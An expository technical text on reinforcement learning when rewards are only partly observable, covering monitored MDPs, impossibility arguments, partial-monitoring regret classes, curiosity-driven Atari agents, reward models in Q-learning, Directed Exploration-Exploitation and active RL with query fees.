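1. Before the first step, the agent has observed nothing, so it has the same probability of pressing LEFT in Plus and in Minus.
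2. Each button leads to the same observations in both environments. The agent computes its bonus from those observations, so the bonus is also the same.
3. The agent learns from the observations and the bonus, so it again has the same probability of pressing LEFT at the next step. The argument then repeats for every later step.

Let p be the probability of pressing LEFT at some step. In Plus, the best choice earns 1 and the agent earns p on average, so it loses 1 − p. In Minus, the best choice earns 0 and the agent earns −p on average, so it loses p. The two losses add up to 1 whatever p is, so the larger is at least 1/2. Over a long run with γ = 0.99, the discounted losses in the two environments add up to 100, so the agent loses at least 50 in one of them.

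A different bonus can change p, but this only moves the loss from one environment to the other. The table shows the results for some simple rules.

| Rule | Long-run p | Loss per step in Plus | Loss per step in Minus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of β/√N, where N counts presses, with ⊥ read as zero | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Bonus of β/√N, where N counts observed rewards | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction-error bonus, if LEFT also shows static | 1 | 0 | 1 |
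| Assume that a hidden reward is −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the agent counts button presses, both buttons have an estimated reward of zero and the agent alternates between them to keep the counts equal. If it counts observed rewards instead, the count for LEFT never rises and its bonus never shrinks, so the agent keeps trying to observe the reward forever. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* identifies this as the reason ordinary optimism fails when a reward is never observable.

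The argument also holds when the stakes are unequal. If LEFT gives a reward of either +a or −b, the agent loses a(1 − p) in one environment and bp in the other. It minimizes the larger loss by making the two equal, which gives p = a/(a + b) and a loss of ab/(a + b). If the possible gain is 1 and the possible penalty is 9, the loss is 0.9 per step.

If the agent could see the reward for LEFT, it could tell which environment it was in after pressing LEFT once. In Plus and Minus, the agent never sees that reward, so it learns nothing about the value of LEFT no matter how many times it presses it.

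### Solvable, unsolvable and hopeless problems

In the appendix to their paper, Parisi and colleagues turn this kind of comparison into a definition. They take two monitored MDPs, m₁ and m₂, with the same states, actions, transitions and monitor rewards. The two are indistinguishable if

P(h | m₁, π) = P(h | m₂, π)

for every policy π and every finite history h of what the agent observes. All monitored MDPs with the same states, actions, transitions and monitor rewards then fall into separate groups, and the agent can at most find out which group it is in. This gives the following classes:

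- A problem is solvable if at least one policy is optimal for every member of its group.
- It is unsolvable if no policy is optimal for all of them.
- An unsolvable problem is hopeless if its group contains every monitored MDP with those states, actions, transitions and monitor rewards. This happens when the monitor always returns ⊥.

Plus and Minus are unsolvable. A program that always presses LEFT and never learns anything is optimal in Plus, but only by luck. Parisi and colleagues therefore judge an algorithm by whether it finds an optimal policy for every problem in a group. No algorithm can do this for an unsolvable group, because it must settle on the same policy for all members, and that policy is suboptimal for at least one.

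A problem can still be solvable when one of its rewards is hidden. Suppose a robot must cross an unmonitored hallway exactly once, at the start, no matter how it then does its chores. The unknown reward for crossing adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it does not affect which policy is best. By the definition above, the problem is solvable if the robot can observe all its other rewards. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* uses a stricter definition, under which a problem is unsolvable if even one environment reward is never observable.

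The word "hopeless" also has two meanings. For Parisi and colleagues, the two-button problem is unsolvable but not hopeless, because the agent can learn that RIGHT gives a reward of 0. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* calls a problem hopeless if every policy is optimal for some reward function that fits the observations. The two-button problem meets that definition because LEFT might also give 0, which would make all policies equally good. If there were a third button with a reward of −1 that the agent observes, the agent could learn to avoid it but still couldn't choose between LEFT and RIGHT. The problem would then be unsolvable but not hopeless under either definition.

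### The same classes in partial monitoring

An older theory, partial monitoring, deals with hidden payoffs in repeated choices without changing states. Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2013) describe the set-up in *Partial monitoring*. In every round, the learner picks an action and the environment picks an outcome. Together these determine a loss and a feedback signal, and the learner sees only the signal. The learner tries to limit its regret, the difference between its total loss and that of the best fixed action.

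The theory classifies games by how fast the best learner's worst-case regret grows with the number of rounds T. Variants of the two-button problem illustrate all four classes. In these variants, LEFT pays +1 in some rounds and −1 in others, and the learner does not know how often it pays each. The last column omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Variant | Class | Regret grows as | For T = 1,000,000 |
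|---|---|---|---|
| RIGHT visibly pays 2 | trivial | 0 | 0 |
| LEFT shows its reward | easy | √T | 1,000 |
| LEFT shows its reward only if the learner pays 0.2 | hard | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| LEFT never shows its reward | hopeless | T | 1,000,000 |

The rate for the hard game comes from a trade-off. To see n rewards, the learner gives up an amount of reward proportional to n. Its estimate of the average reward for LEFT is then off by about 1/√n, so choosing the wrong button for the remaining rounds can lose about T/√n. The sum of n and T/√n is smallest when n is roughly T^(2/3), which makes both terms about that size. In the easy game, the learner gets the same information by pressing LEFT, which loses little reward when the two buttons are almost equally good.

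Exploration cannot help in a hopeless game. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) describes these as games in which no information can determine the best action, for example because two actions give the same feedback. The average loss per round then does not shrink, however long the learner plays.

According to *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012), Piccolboni and Schindelhauer characterised the hopeless games in 2001. They also showed that regret in all other games need not grow faster than T^(3/4), a bound that later work lowered to T^(2/3). In *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018) extended the division into four classes to all finite games and corrected errors in previous analyses.

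The term "hopeless" in partial monitoring is closer in meaning to "unsolvable" in monitored MDPs than to "hopeless" in monitored MDPs. With the third button, which gives a visible reward of −1, the learner can discover something useful, but its regret still grows in proportion to T because it cannot compare LEFT with RIGHT. A partial monitoring problem is hopeless if the learner cannot compare even one pair of actions that could each be the best.

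### Agents that play well on curiosity alone

The best-known evidence against the argument comes from video games. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents on a prediction-error bonus alone in 48 Atari games and used the game score only to evaluate them. The agents outscored a random agent in 75% of the games with features learned as in ICM, and in 70% with features from a fixed random network. In some games, they scored about as well as agents trained on the score itself. An agent that also saw no rewards discovered 11 levels in *Super Mario Bros.*

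Burda and colleagues removed a less obvious source of information, the signal that a game has ended. An agent that earns +1 for every step it stays alive can get a high score in *Breakout*, so the end signal can reveal information about the reward. Without this signal, dying took the agent back to the start of the game. The agent still learned to avoid dying, because it had seen the start many times and could predict what would happen there.

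*Breakout* also shows why a curious agent can score points. The player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and each brick the ball hits disappears and earns points. As more bricks disappear, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict, which increases the bonus. The agent therefore collects points as a by-product of looking for new patterns. Burda and colleagues suggest this is common because game designers guide players through a game by rewarding them for reaching new things.

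This does not contradict the proof. If a second version of *Breakout* had the same images and controls but took away a point for each brick instead of adding one, a curious agent that sees no rewards would play both versions identically. An agent that averaged 100 points in the ordinary version would average −100 in the other, where doing nothing would be better. The agent does well in the real game because the designers happened to reward behavior that also produces novelty.

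When the bonus and the game's reward favour different behaviour, an agent that observes only the bonus cannot correct itself. In a few games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agent did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues also had two curious agents play *Pong* against each other. The rallies grew until they exceeded a limit of the emulator and the background began to change colour at random. Long rallies appeal to an agent that seeks novelty, even though winning requires ending them.

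Beating a random agent is also a low standard, and Atari games are fairly simple. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) states that agents cannot clear the more complex Game Boy games with curiosity alone.

### Internal rewards that serve a goal

A more serious objection is that a designer can choose an internal reward because it leads to the right behaviour. In 2010 Singh and colleagues proposed judging an internal reward by how well the agents that learn from it do at the designer's own goal. The best internal reward may look quite different from that goal. In evolution, for example, an animal never observes how many descendants it will have, but it likes sweet food and dislikes pain, and these preferences helped its ancestors survive.

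With F for the designer's measure of success, the search for an internal reward r can be written as

best r = the r that maximises the average of F(behaviour of an agent trained on r)

The search for a reward has to measure F, but the agent does not have to observe it. In the two-button problem, a search that measures the true return in Plus will select a reward for pressing LEFT, and one in Minus will select a reward for pressing RIGHT. An agent with the selected reward acts correctly from the first step without ever observing a payment for LEFT. The information about LEFT comes from the returns of earlier agents, which the search measured.

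If nobody can measure F, the search has the same problem as the agent. Each candidate reward produces the same observations in Plus as in Minus, so the search cannot identify the right one. Metoyer's evolutionary search in MiniGrid, for example, relied on success rates from the training tasks. A hand-written internal reward also depends on the designer's knowledge.

An inherited reward can also go out of date. Suppose a search runs in Plus and a designer then deploys the agent in Minus. The agent keeps pressing LEFT and loses 1 per step, and nothing it observes shows that the environment's reward has changed. Designed rewards are still often the most practical way to tell an agent what matters, provided someone checks periodically that they fit the task.

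### Exploring first and receiving the reward later

An agent can also explore before anyone has decided what it should do. Jin and colleagues studied this setting, called reward-free exploration, in 2020. The agent first explores without environment reward and learns how its actions change the state. Someone then supplies a reward function, and the agent plans a good policy for it without exploring again.

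This works because an environment's transitions do not depend on its rewards. In the column of five cells, an agent can learn what "up" and "down" do in every cell without knowing where the goal is. Once someone tells it which end gives a reward of 1, it can calculate the Q-values for that goal. The same experience is enough for either goal, and for any other reward that depends on the state and action.

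Exploration bonuses are well suited to the first stage, where the aim is to cover the whole environment. But the method still needs a reward. In the two-button problem, the agent can finish the first stage knowing exactly what each button does to the state, yet it has no reason to prefer one until it is told whether LEFT gives a reward of +1 or −1.

The experience also has to be useful for the later task, and in large environments it may not be. Ashok and colleagues tested a version of this with a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text. In the exploration stage, a separate agent earned a bonus for reaching screens unlike those it had already seen. The model then used the most novel sequences to write guides to each series of games, and used those guides when given tasks such as "Unlock the door".

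Over 500 tasks in ten games, the guides raised the average share of completed tasks only from 40.7% to 41.5%. In *Bomberman Pocket* the share rose from 72% to 88%, but in the first *Deja Vu* game it fell by 29% relative to the model without a guide. The tasks supplied the goals, so the weak result reflects how hard it was to turn exploration into useful knowledge. This difficulty is in addition to the problem of the missing reward.

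### A learner that makes its own reward

*Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (Li, June 2026) appears to go further. It trains agents that never receive the environment reward and reports good results on two standard tasks. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. In Taxi, it picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. The table gives the average environment return over 30 runs.

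| Signal the agent learned from | CartPole | Taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Li's internal reward | 243.2 | 7.2 |
| Prediction error | 80.8 | −1,263 |
| RND bonus | 62.0 | −1,283 |
| Zero at every step | 9.3 | −772 |

Li's agent reached the goal in 99.9% of its Taxi evaluations, far more often than agents given exploration bonuses. This shows that an internal reward can be much more useful than a bonus for novelty.

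The agent predicts its next observations and records the size of its errors over the next K steps, n₁ to n_K. A fixed formula then scores the action:

score = 1.35(n₁ − n_K) − 0.38 × (average of n₂ to n_K) − 0.75 × max(0, n_K − n₁)

If the errors after an action are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2, the score is 1.08 − 0.13 − 0 = 0.95. If the errors are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, the score is −1.08 − 0.29 − 0.60 = −1.97. The agent subtracts the score for doing nothing and learns to predict the result, which becomes its internal reward. It therefore prefers actions after which the world becomes predictable again, and avoids those after which its prediction errors grow.

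The agent's preference for predictable states is built in. The agent learns from experience only which actions lead back to such states. Li tested how much the choice of action depends on the weights in the formula. Using other weights with the same signs left the top-ranked action unchanged in 92% to 94% of cases, while reversing the signs changed it in every case.

In CartPole, this assumption probably suits the task, since a balanced pole is easier to predict than a falling one. If a second version of the task looked the same but rewarded the agent, unobserved, for letting the pole fall, an agent with Li's internal reward would behave exactly as before and do badly. The two versions are another pair like Plus and Minus.

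Li's theoretical guarantee has the same limit. It bounds how much the learned policy loses by

2ε_R/(1 − γ) + 2ε_Q/(1 − γ)

where ε_R is the error in the learned internal reward and ε_Q measures how far the policy is from the best one for that learned reward. The loss is in terms of an ideal internal reward. Even if both errors are zero, the bound says nothing about the environment reward. Li is explicit that the agent does without an environment reward but not without an internal evaluation.

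The agent also received a signal when an episode ended, which Burda and colleagues had removed from their experiments. In CartPole, an episode normally ends when the pole falls too far, so the signal is closely related to the reward. The agents in the other rows also received it, so it does not by itself explain why Li's method did better. But it means the experiment does not test an agent that has no information about how well it is doing.

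### When the proof does not apply

The proof assumes that the agent has no prior knowledge about the hidden reward. Suppose instead that it starts with a probability q that it is in Plus. Pressing LEFT then earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, so the agent should press it if q is above 1/2. At q = 0.9 it earns 0.8 per step on average, a good result. But q has to come from outside. After any history h, the agent's updated belief is

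q P(h) / (q P(h) + (1 − q) P(h)) = q

because h is equally likely in both environments. Experience can neither confirm the belief nor correct it. The preference for predictability in Li's agent and the choice of a novelty bonus for a video game both act as beliefs of this kind, even if nobody writes them down as probabilities.

The proof also assumes that observed rewards reveal nothing about the hidden one, but in many tasks they do. A robot that gets negative feedback for spilling water while washing dishes could reasonably infer that spilling water while watering plants is also bad. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* reports near-optimal policies in formally unsolvable problems, because a neural network generalized from observed rewards to similar places where the agent saw none. The agent then assumes that similar situations have similar rewards, which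 can be wrong.

Finally, the proof assumes that the agent has no other signal of the outcome. If a lamp lights up after each press of LEFT in Plus but stays dark in Minus, the agent can distinguish the two environments, and the proof no longer covers this pair. But there may be another environment in which the lamp lights up and LEFT gives a reward of −1. An agent that sees the light cannot tell that environment from Plus unless it knows what the lamp means. With a bonus, the agent may notice the lamp and even learn exactly when it lights up, without learning whether the light indicates a good outcome. However, if the agent sees the lamp and the reward together while its owner is at home, it can learn the connection and use the lamp when the owner is out.

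## Learning the task when rewards are observed only some of the time

An agent that sees only some of its rewards can still learn the best policy, including how to act when its rewards are hidden. It needs a way to apply what it learned from observed rewards to the steps where it receives ⊥ instead of the reward, such as a learned reward model. It may also have to take actions that reduce its reward just to see more rewards. This is harder to achieve, because an optimistic agent avoids any action that it knows will reduce its reward.

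### Five ways to handle a missing reward

When they introduced the monitored MDP, the formal model of such tasks, Parisi and colleagues tested five ways of handling ⊥ in Q-learning. They used a grid of 3 × 3 cells in which the agent starts in the top left corner. Entering the goal pays 1 and ends the episode. The grid came in three versions:

- Simple: with each move, the agent can ask to see the reward, for a fee of 0.2.
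- Penalty: the same, but some cells give a reward of −10.
- Button: the penalty cells remain, but the agent cannot ask. It switches monitoring on or off by pushing against a button in the bottom right cell, and pays 0.2 per step while monitoring is on. Each episode starts with monitoring on or off at random.

The best policy reaches the goal, avoids the penalties and never asks to see the reward. In the Button grid, it also switches monitoring off on the way to the goal if monitoring was on at the start. Parisi and colleagues trained each variant 100 times per grid, with γ = 0.99. Every run settled on the behaviour in the table within 10,000 steps.

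| Treatment of ⊥ | Simple | Penalty | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read it as zero | asks in order to see the goal reward | crosses penalty cells without asking | crosses penalty cells and switches monitoring on |
| Skip the update | always asks | always asks | acts at random when monitoring is off |
| Two value functions, added together | best policy | best policy | walks into a wall at the start when monitoring is on |
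| Two value functions, environment first | best policy | best policy | never switches monitoring off |
| Reward model | best policy | best policy | best policy |

Treating ⊥ as zero distorts both good and bad rewards. Entering the goal without observing the reward is worth 1, but the agent records 0. If it asks to see the reward, it records 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so it asks and loses 0.2 unnecessarily. As in the three-state example, it also counts unobserved penalties as zero, so it crosses penalty cells without asking. Replacing ⊥ with other fixed numbers also gave poor results.

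If the agent skips the update whenever the reward is unobserved, it learns only from complete information, but the Q-table entries for the skipped steps never change from their starting values. The agent learns to reach the goal only with monitoring on, so it keeps incurring the penalty for it. In the Button grid, it learns nothing about what to do while monitoring is off. Skipping the update also discards the monitor reward, which the agent observes at every step.

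### Why two value functions are not enough

The two variants in the middle of the table keep that information. They learn one value function from the environment rewards the agent sees and another from the monitor rewards. The difficulty is choosing an action based on both functions.

Suppose the agent adds the two values and takes the action with the highest sum. It starts in the middle of a row of three cells, A, B and C. Moving to A ends the episode with an environment reward of 1, and moving to C ends it with a monitor reward of 1. The agent can also stay in B for a reward of 0. The values below are for γ = 0.99.

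| Action in B | Environment value | Monitor value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.98 |

The environment value of staying is calculated as if the agent will go to A next, while the monitor value is calculated as if it will go to C. The agent cannot do both, but the sum counts both rewards, so the agent stays in B forever and earns nothing. A similar conflict arises in the Button grid. From the start, the environment value is highest for taking the safe path down. The monitor value is highest for going right, across the penalty cells, because this ends the episode and the fees sooner. The sum of the two values is highest for bumping into the wall.

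The other variant first picks the move with the best environment value, then picks a monitor action. This works if the agent controls the monitor through separate actions, such as asking. In the Button grid, however, pressing the button is itself a move that earns no environment reward, so the agent leaves monitoring on and loses 0.2 per step until it reaches the goal.

### The reward model

The fifth variant keeps a table R̂ with one entry for each environment state sᵉ and environment action aᵉ. Whenever the agent sees an environment reward rᵉ, it raises the count N(sᵉ, aᵉ) by 1 and updates the average:

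R̂(sᵉ, aᵉ) ← R̂(sᵉ, aᵉ) + [ rᵉ − R̂(sᵉ, aᵉ) ] / N(sᵉ, aᵉ)

If it receives ⊥, both stay as they are. At every step, whether or not it saw the reward, it then updates the Q-value:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ R̂(sᵉ, aᵉ) + rᵐ + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s and a cover both the environment and the monitor, and rᵐ is the monitor reward.

Suppose the agent has entered a penalty cell once while asking, so R̂ holds −10 for that move. If it later makes the same move without asking, the update uses −10 instead of zero. Once the agent has seen the goal reward, entering the goal is worth 1 without asking and 0.8 with asking, so it stops asking.

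This works because R̂ doesn't depend on the monitor, which affects what the agent sees but not what it earns. The Q-table does include the monitor and holds one value for each combined action, so the agent can weigh the step it takes to press the button against the fees that pressing it saves.

### When the reward model finds the best policy

Parisi and colleagues prove that this algorithm converges to the best policy in any monitored MDP with finitely many states and actions, provided that three conditions hold:

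- The agent can get from any combination of environment and monitor state to any other. A camera that breaks for good violates this condition.
- For every environment state and action, there is some situation in which the agent can see the reward. A robot whose owner never watches it water the plants fails here. Monitored MBIE-EB, the algorithm in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, handles such cases.
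- The monitor shows either the true reward or ⊥. A monitor that clips −10 to −1 violates this.

The agent must also explore in a suitable way. It has to keep trying every action in every state for ever, but less and less often, so that in the end it nearly always takes the action with the highest Q-value. The learning rate α has to shrink at a suitable pace, for example as 1/n on the nth update of an entry. The proof then has four steps:

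1. The agent tries every combination of environment and monitor infinitely often, so it sees the true reward for every environment state and action infinitely often.
2. The averages in R̂ therefore approach the true expected rewards.
3. The return is a sum, so replacing each reward by its expected value leaves every policy's expected return unchanged. With accurate averages, the agent is solving the original problem.
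4. In the limit, the update is the same as ordinary Q-learning with visible rewards, which converges to the best policy under these conditions.

The conditions are sufficient but perhaps not necessary. Some distortions of the reward, such as potential-based shaping, leave the best policy unchanged, so a monitor may not have to be truthful.

The proof does not establish how long learning takes. Parisi and colleagues compared the algorithm with one that received the same monitoring penalties but always saw the environment reward. The algorithm that always saw the reward learned faster in all three grids. It learned up to twice as fast when the rewards were noisy, because the other algorithm's reward model needs several observations to average out the noise. The gap was larger with more complicated monitors.

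The results partly carry over to neural networks. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* tests a robot that waters eight plants in a 10 × 10 grid. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one. One network is trained on the rewards the robot observed to predict the reward, and a DQN agent learns from those predictions. This agent learned nearly optimal policies in some settings, whereas agents that treated an unobserved reward (⊥) as zero or skipped the update could still learn poor ones.

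### Why optimism fails in the corridor

The convergence proof assumes that the agent explores enough, and hidden rewards can prevent this. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, illustrate the problem with a corridor that has a small coin near the start and a large one at the far end. Collecting either coin ends the episode. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to collect the large coin without pressing the button, but the agent has to press it during training to learn that the large coin is worth more.

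For example, suppose the small coin is worth 0.1 and is one step to the left, while the large coin is worth 1 and is eight steps to the right. Pressing the button takes one step and gives a reward of −0.2, and γ is 0.99. An optimistic agent starts by assuming each coin is worth 2.

| Plan | Agent's estimate | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| Go right | 1.86 | 0.93 |
| Press the button, then go left | 1.78 | −0.10 |
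| Press the button, then go right | 1.65 | 0.72 |

The agent goes left. If it could see the reward, its estimate for the small coin would drop to 0.1 and it would go right in the next episode. But because it hasn't pressed the button, it sees ⊥ instead of the reward, so the estimate stays at 2 and it goes left again in every episode. An optimistic agent explores an action because that action might be the best one. Pressing the button can never be part of the best plan, so an optimistic agent has no reason to press it.

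Posterior sampling, another common method, fails for the same reason. The agent assigns probabilities to a set of possible worlds, draws one at random and follows the best policy for it. The coins have known values in each possible world, so the best policy never gives up reward to see them. Methods based on information gain can sacrifice reward to gain information, but they often need too much computation even in small tasks.

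A reward model alone does not solve the problem. It starts with a guess for each coin's reward, and the agent computes its Q-values from these guesses. If the guesses favour the small coin, the agent goes left and avoids the button, because by its Q-values pressing the button only lowers the expected return. The agent therefore observes no coin rewards, and the guesses stay wrong. Random actions can correct them, but only if the agent happens to press the button and also reaches the large coin while monitoring is on.

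An ordinary exploration bonus does not reliably solve the problem either. If the agent adds the bonus to the reward and learns a single Q-value from the sum, the wrong guesses still influence where it goes. The bonus also has to be large enough to offset the penalty for pressing the button.

### Directed Exploration-Exploitation

Parisi and colleagues therefore take exploration out of the hands of the Q-values. Their method, Directed Exploration-Exploitation, repeats three steps:

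1. The agent finds the state-action pair that it has tried least often. Pairs include the monitor, so collecting the large coin with monitoring on and collecting it with monitoring off are different pairs. The agent breaks ties in a fixed order, which keeps it from changing its goal on the way.
2. It computes the ratio log t / N, where t is the number of steps so far and N is the count of that pair.
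3. If the ratio is above a threshold, the agent moves towards the pair. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value.

In the experiments, the threshold was 0.01. After 10,000 steps, log t is 9.2, so the agent exploits only if it has tried every pair at least 921 times. After a million steps, it needs at least 1,382 tries of each pair. The required count grows by only half while the number of steps grows 100-fold, so the agent can spend a growing share of its time exploiting.

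To reach the chosen pair, the agent learns a successor function for every pair. Each function gives the highest discounted number of times the agent could reach its pair, unlike the successor representation, which depends on the agent's current policy. The agent learns each function by Q-learning, with an artificial reward of 1 for reaching the pair and 0 otherwise. It always observes this reward, whatever the monitor does, so errors in the reward model cannot affect the route it learns.

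Because of discounting, the agent usually takes the quickest route, but it can prefer a riskier one that is slower on average. Suppose one route always takes 10 steps, while another takes 1 step half the time and 25 steps otherwise, for an average of 13. With γ = 0.9, the first arrival is worth 0.35 on the first route and 0.49 on the second.

In the corridor, the agent soon presses the button because that pair has a count of zero. It then has to try the pairs in which monitoring is on, including those that collect the coins. It sees rewards of 0.1 and 1, the reward model stores them, and the Q-values eventually become highest for collecting the large coin without pressing the button.

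Parisi and colleagues prove that the agent tries every pair infinitely often and that the share of steps it spends exploring still falls to zero. On average, this share is below

|S||A| D (log t / τ + 1) / t

where |S||A| is the number of pairs, τ is the threshold, and D is a limit on the expected number of steps to reach any pair from any state. With 100 pairs, D = 10 and τ = 0.01, the bound is above 1 after a million steps and therefore says nothing. After 100 million steps, it is below 2%.

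### The comparison with five other methods

Parisi and colleagues tested the method in eight small environments, most of them grids with a large coin worth 1 and a small one worth 0.1. Some also had quicksand or toxic clouds. They ran each environment with rewards fully visible and with each of five monitors.

| Monitor | How the agent gets to see a reward |
|---|---|
| Random | It sees each coin or penalty with a probability of 50% |
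| Ask | It asks, for a fee of 0.2 |
| Button | It switches monitoring on, for 0.2 per step |
| Random experts | It asks the one expert out of four who is available, for 0.2 |
| Level up | It takes a sequence of monitor actions in the right order, for 0.2 each; a mistake resets the sequence |

The five rival methods were a purely optimistic agent, ε-greedy exploration, and ε-greedy exploration with one of three additions based on counts. The first added an exploration bonus of 0.01/√N to the agent's reward, the second added a similar term to the Q-values when the agent chose an action, and the third replaced the plain count with a learned estimate of future counts. All agents used the same kind of reward model, and each result is an average over 100 runs.

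Directed Exploration-Exploitation was the only method that found the best policy in the vast majority of runs for all environments and monitors. Pure optimism worked very well with full visibility and no randomness, but it settled on worse policies when half of the rewards were hidden at random. The other methods did better when rewards were hidden at random, but did badly when the agent had to act to see them. In RiverSwim, where the current often pushes the agent back, Directed Exploration-Exploitation was not significantly better than the others, but it was never worse.

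The number of rewards the agents saw helps explain the result. In a 6 × 6 grid with the Ask monitor, the directed agent saw rewards on about 7,500 of 15,000 steps, or half, as expected from an agent that tries asking and not asking equally often. The other agents saw far fewer. In one RiverSwim run with the button, the directed agent had tried every pair at least 374 times after 40,000 steps, while the other agents had never tried some of the pairs with monitoring on.

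These scores exclude the reward lost by exploring during training, because Parisi and colleagues paused training at regular intervals and tested the policy with the highest Q-values, without any exploration. During training, the ratio never fell to the threshold of 0.01, so the directed agent never switched to exploiting. In the 6 × 6 grid, the fees for its 7,500 requests totaled 1,500. The shortest route to the large coin takes 11 steps, so even a perfect agent could have earned only about 1,360 from coins in the same time. The method suits training in a simulator, or a short training period before long use, better than a task in which the reward from every step matters.

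The test of the exploration bonus is also narrow. The bonus for a first visit was 0.01, only a twentieth of the fee for seeing one reward. A larger bonus might have led the agent to see its rewards more often, but it could also have distracted it from the coins.

To try every pair equally often, the agent must repeatedly enter toxic clouds, which carry a penalty of 10, and repeat actions while monitoring is off, when it learns nothing about rewards from them. Parisi and colleagues suggest that an agent with a model of the monitor could plan which rewards to observe, for example those it has seen least often. Memory also limits this method. The 6 × 6 grid with the Ask monitor has 36 × 5 × 2 = 360 pairs, and the agent needs a successor function for each, or 129,600 numbers in total. For images, a neural network would have to replace these tables, and pseudo-counts would have to replace the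 counts.

### Paying a fee for each reward

In an older line of work, which includes *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), the agent chooses an action at each step and decides whether to observe its reward. It tries to maximise the sum of all rewards, observed or not, minus a fixed amount c for each reward it observes. This is a monitored MDP with a simple monitor that always shows the true reward immediately on request.

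*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a trial of two cheap medical treatments. Having doctors evaluate the result for one more patient costs £5,000. After 200 patients, the treatments look almost equally good, and the researchers have to decide whether another evaluation is worth the money.

When an agent repeatedly chooses between a few options for a known number of rounds, and observing a reward carries a penalty, the best strategy is to observe rewards for a while and then stop for good. If the agent doesn't observe the reward in one round, it starts the next with the same knowledge but fewer rounds in which to use new information, so observing is even less worthwhile than before.

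It is harder to decide when to stop. A single extra observation rarely changes which option looks best, so an agent that considers only the next observation stops too early. Krueger and colleagues' rule, the mind-changing cost heuristic, estimates how many observations m it would take for the second-best option to catch up with the best. The agent pays as long as

c × m < α × expected loss from committing now

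where α is a constant that the designer chooses. For example, suppose the agent has seen nine rewards from the second-best option, whose average is 0.2 below that of the best. The formula in the paper then gives m = 2 × ((9 + 1) × 0.2)² = 8. With a fee of 2, changing its mind would cost 16. If the agent expects to lose 0.01 per round by committing now, it should pay when 10,000 rounds are left, because the expected loss is 100. With 1,000 rounds left, the loss is only 10 and it should stop (taking α = 1). In tests with fees of 2 and 50, the rule was never quite the best, but it coped better than its rivals with both fees.

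In tasks with several states, some rewards are not worth paying to observe, however small the fee. Every game of chess begins from the same position, for example, so a reward for being in that position cannot affect which policy is best. Schulze and Evans compare two simple tasks in which the agent has a real choice in only one state. If the choice comes at the end, the agent should pay to observe rewards only there, but if it comes at the start and leads to two separate routes, every reward along either route matters. Since the agent can learn where its actions lead without paying, it may make sense to begin as in reward-free exploration and then decide which rewards to pay to observe.

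Planning can also run into a circular problem like the one in the corridor. Schulze and Evans first tried an existing planner that simulates many possible futures before each action. The simulated agent accepted a penalty to observe a reward but then often acted as if it had learned nothing, so observing rewards didn't seem worth the penalty. The planner therefore rarely observed real rewards and had little to learn from. Their improved version, BAMCP++, simulates an agent that learns from the rewards it observes.

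One test of BAMCP++ used two options that give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Each observation of a reward subtracted 0.5 from the return. Knowing the better option earns 0.3 more per round than guessing, so five rounds of that gain offset three observations. BAMCP++ came close to the best possible result when there were more than 15 rounds, while the original planner did little better than random choice. The next table compares the average total return of BAMCP++ and two simpler rules on larger tasks.

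| Task | BAMCP++ | Pay for the first N tries | Mind-changing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random tasks with five states | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Choice at the start, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| Choice at the start, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

With 50 episodes of five steps each, BAMCP++ had to plan up to 250 steps ahead, and 200,000 simulations per step were too few. Querying the reward on the first N tries of each action is therefore a sensible starting point, especially for long tasks. But the right N depends on how noisy the rewards are, and the rewards in these tests were all about equally noisy.

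An agent can stop observing a fixed reward once it has an accurate estimate, because the estimate stays accurate. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* that this doesn't carry over to hidden states. A health app that adapts its messages to a user's mood may have to keep asking about it, because the mood changes unpredictably. Its questions can also annoy the user and make the messages less effective. This harm appears only later, and a fixed penalty for asking does not capture it.

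### How a bonus can still help

An exploration bonus can still send the agent to places where the monitor shows rewards. Parisi and colleagues suggest this use of intrinsic motivation in their paper with the five Q-learning variants. The agent would prefer states whose rewards it has not yet seen, and would try new actions where it knows it is being monitored.

Such a bonus has to count observed rewards instead of visits. Suppose the household robot has spilled water 100 times but saw the reward only once, when its owner was home. A bonus of 1/√N is 0.1 if N counts spills and 1 if N counts observed rewards. The larger bonus is better because the robot has only one observation from which to judge spilling. The robot should also receive the bonus only when it sees a reward. Otherwise, it could earn the bonus by spilling water in an empty house.

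In the corridor, a designer could give the agent a bonus of 0.5/√n the nth time it sees the value of a given coin. Ignoring discounting, this bonus is larger than the 0.2 penalty for pressing the button for the first six observations and smaller from the seventh on. The agent therefore has a reason to press the button only until it knows what the coin is worth. The comparison with the five monitors did not include such a bonus.

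The designer should keep the bonus out of the reward model, which would otherwise overestimate the reward for a coin. A second Q-table, trained on the same experience without the bonus, can learn the final policy. The designer can also record how often the agent has seen the reward for each environment action. If that count stays at zero while the agent keeps taking the action, the monitor may never show this reward.

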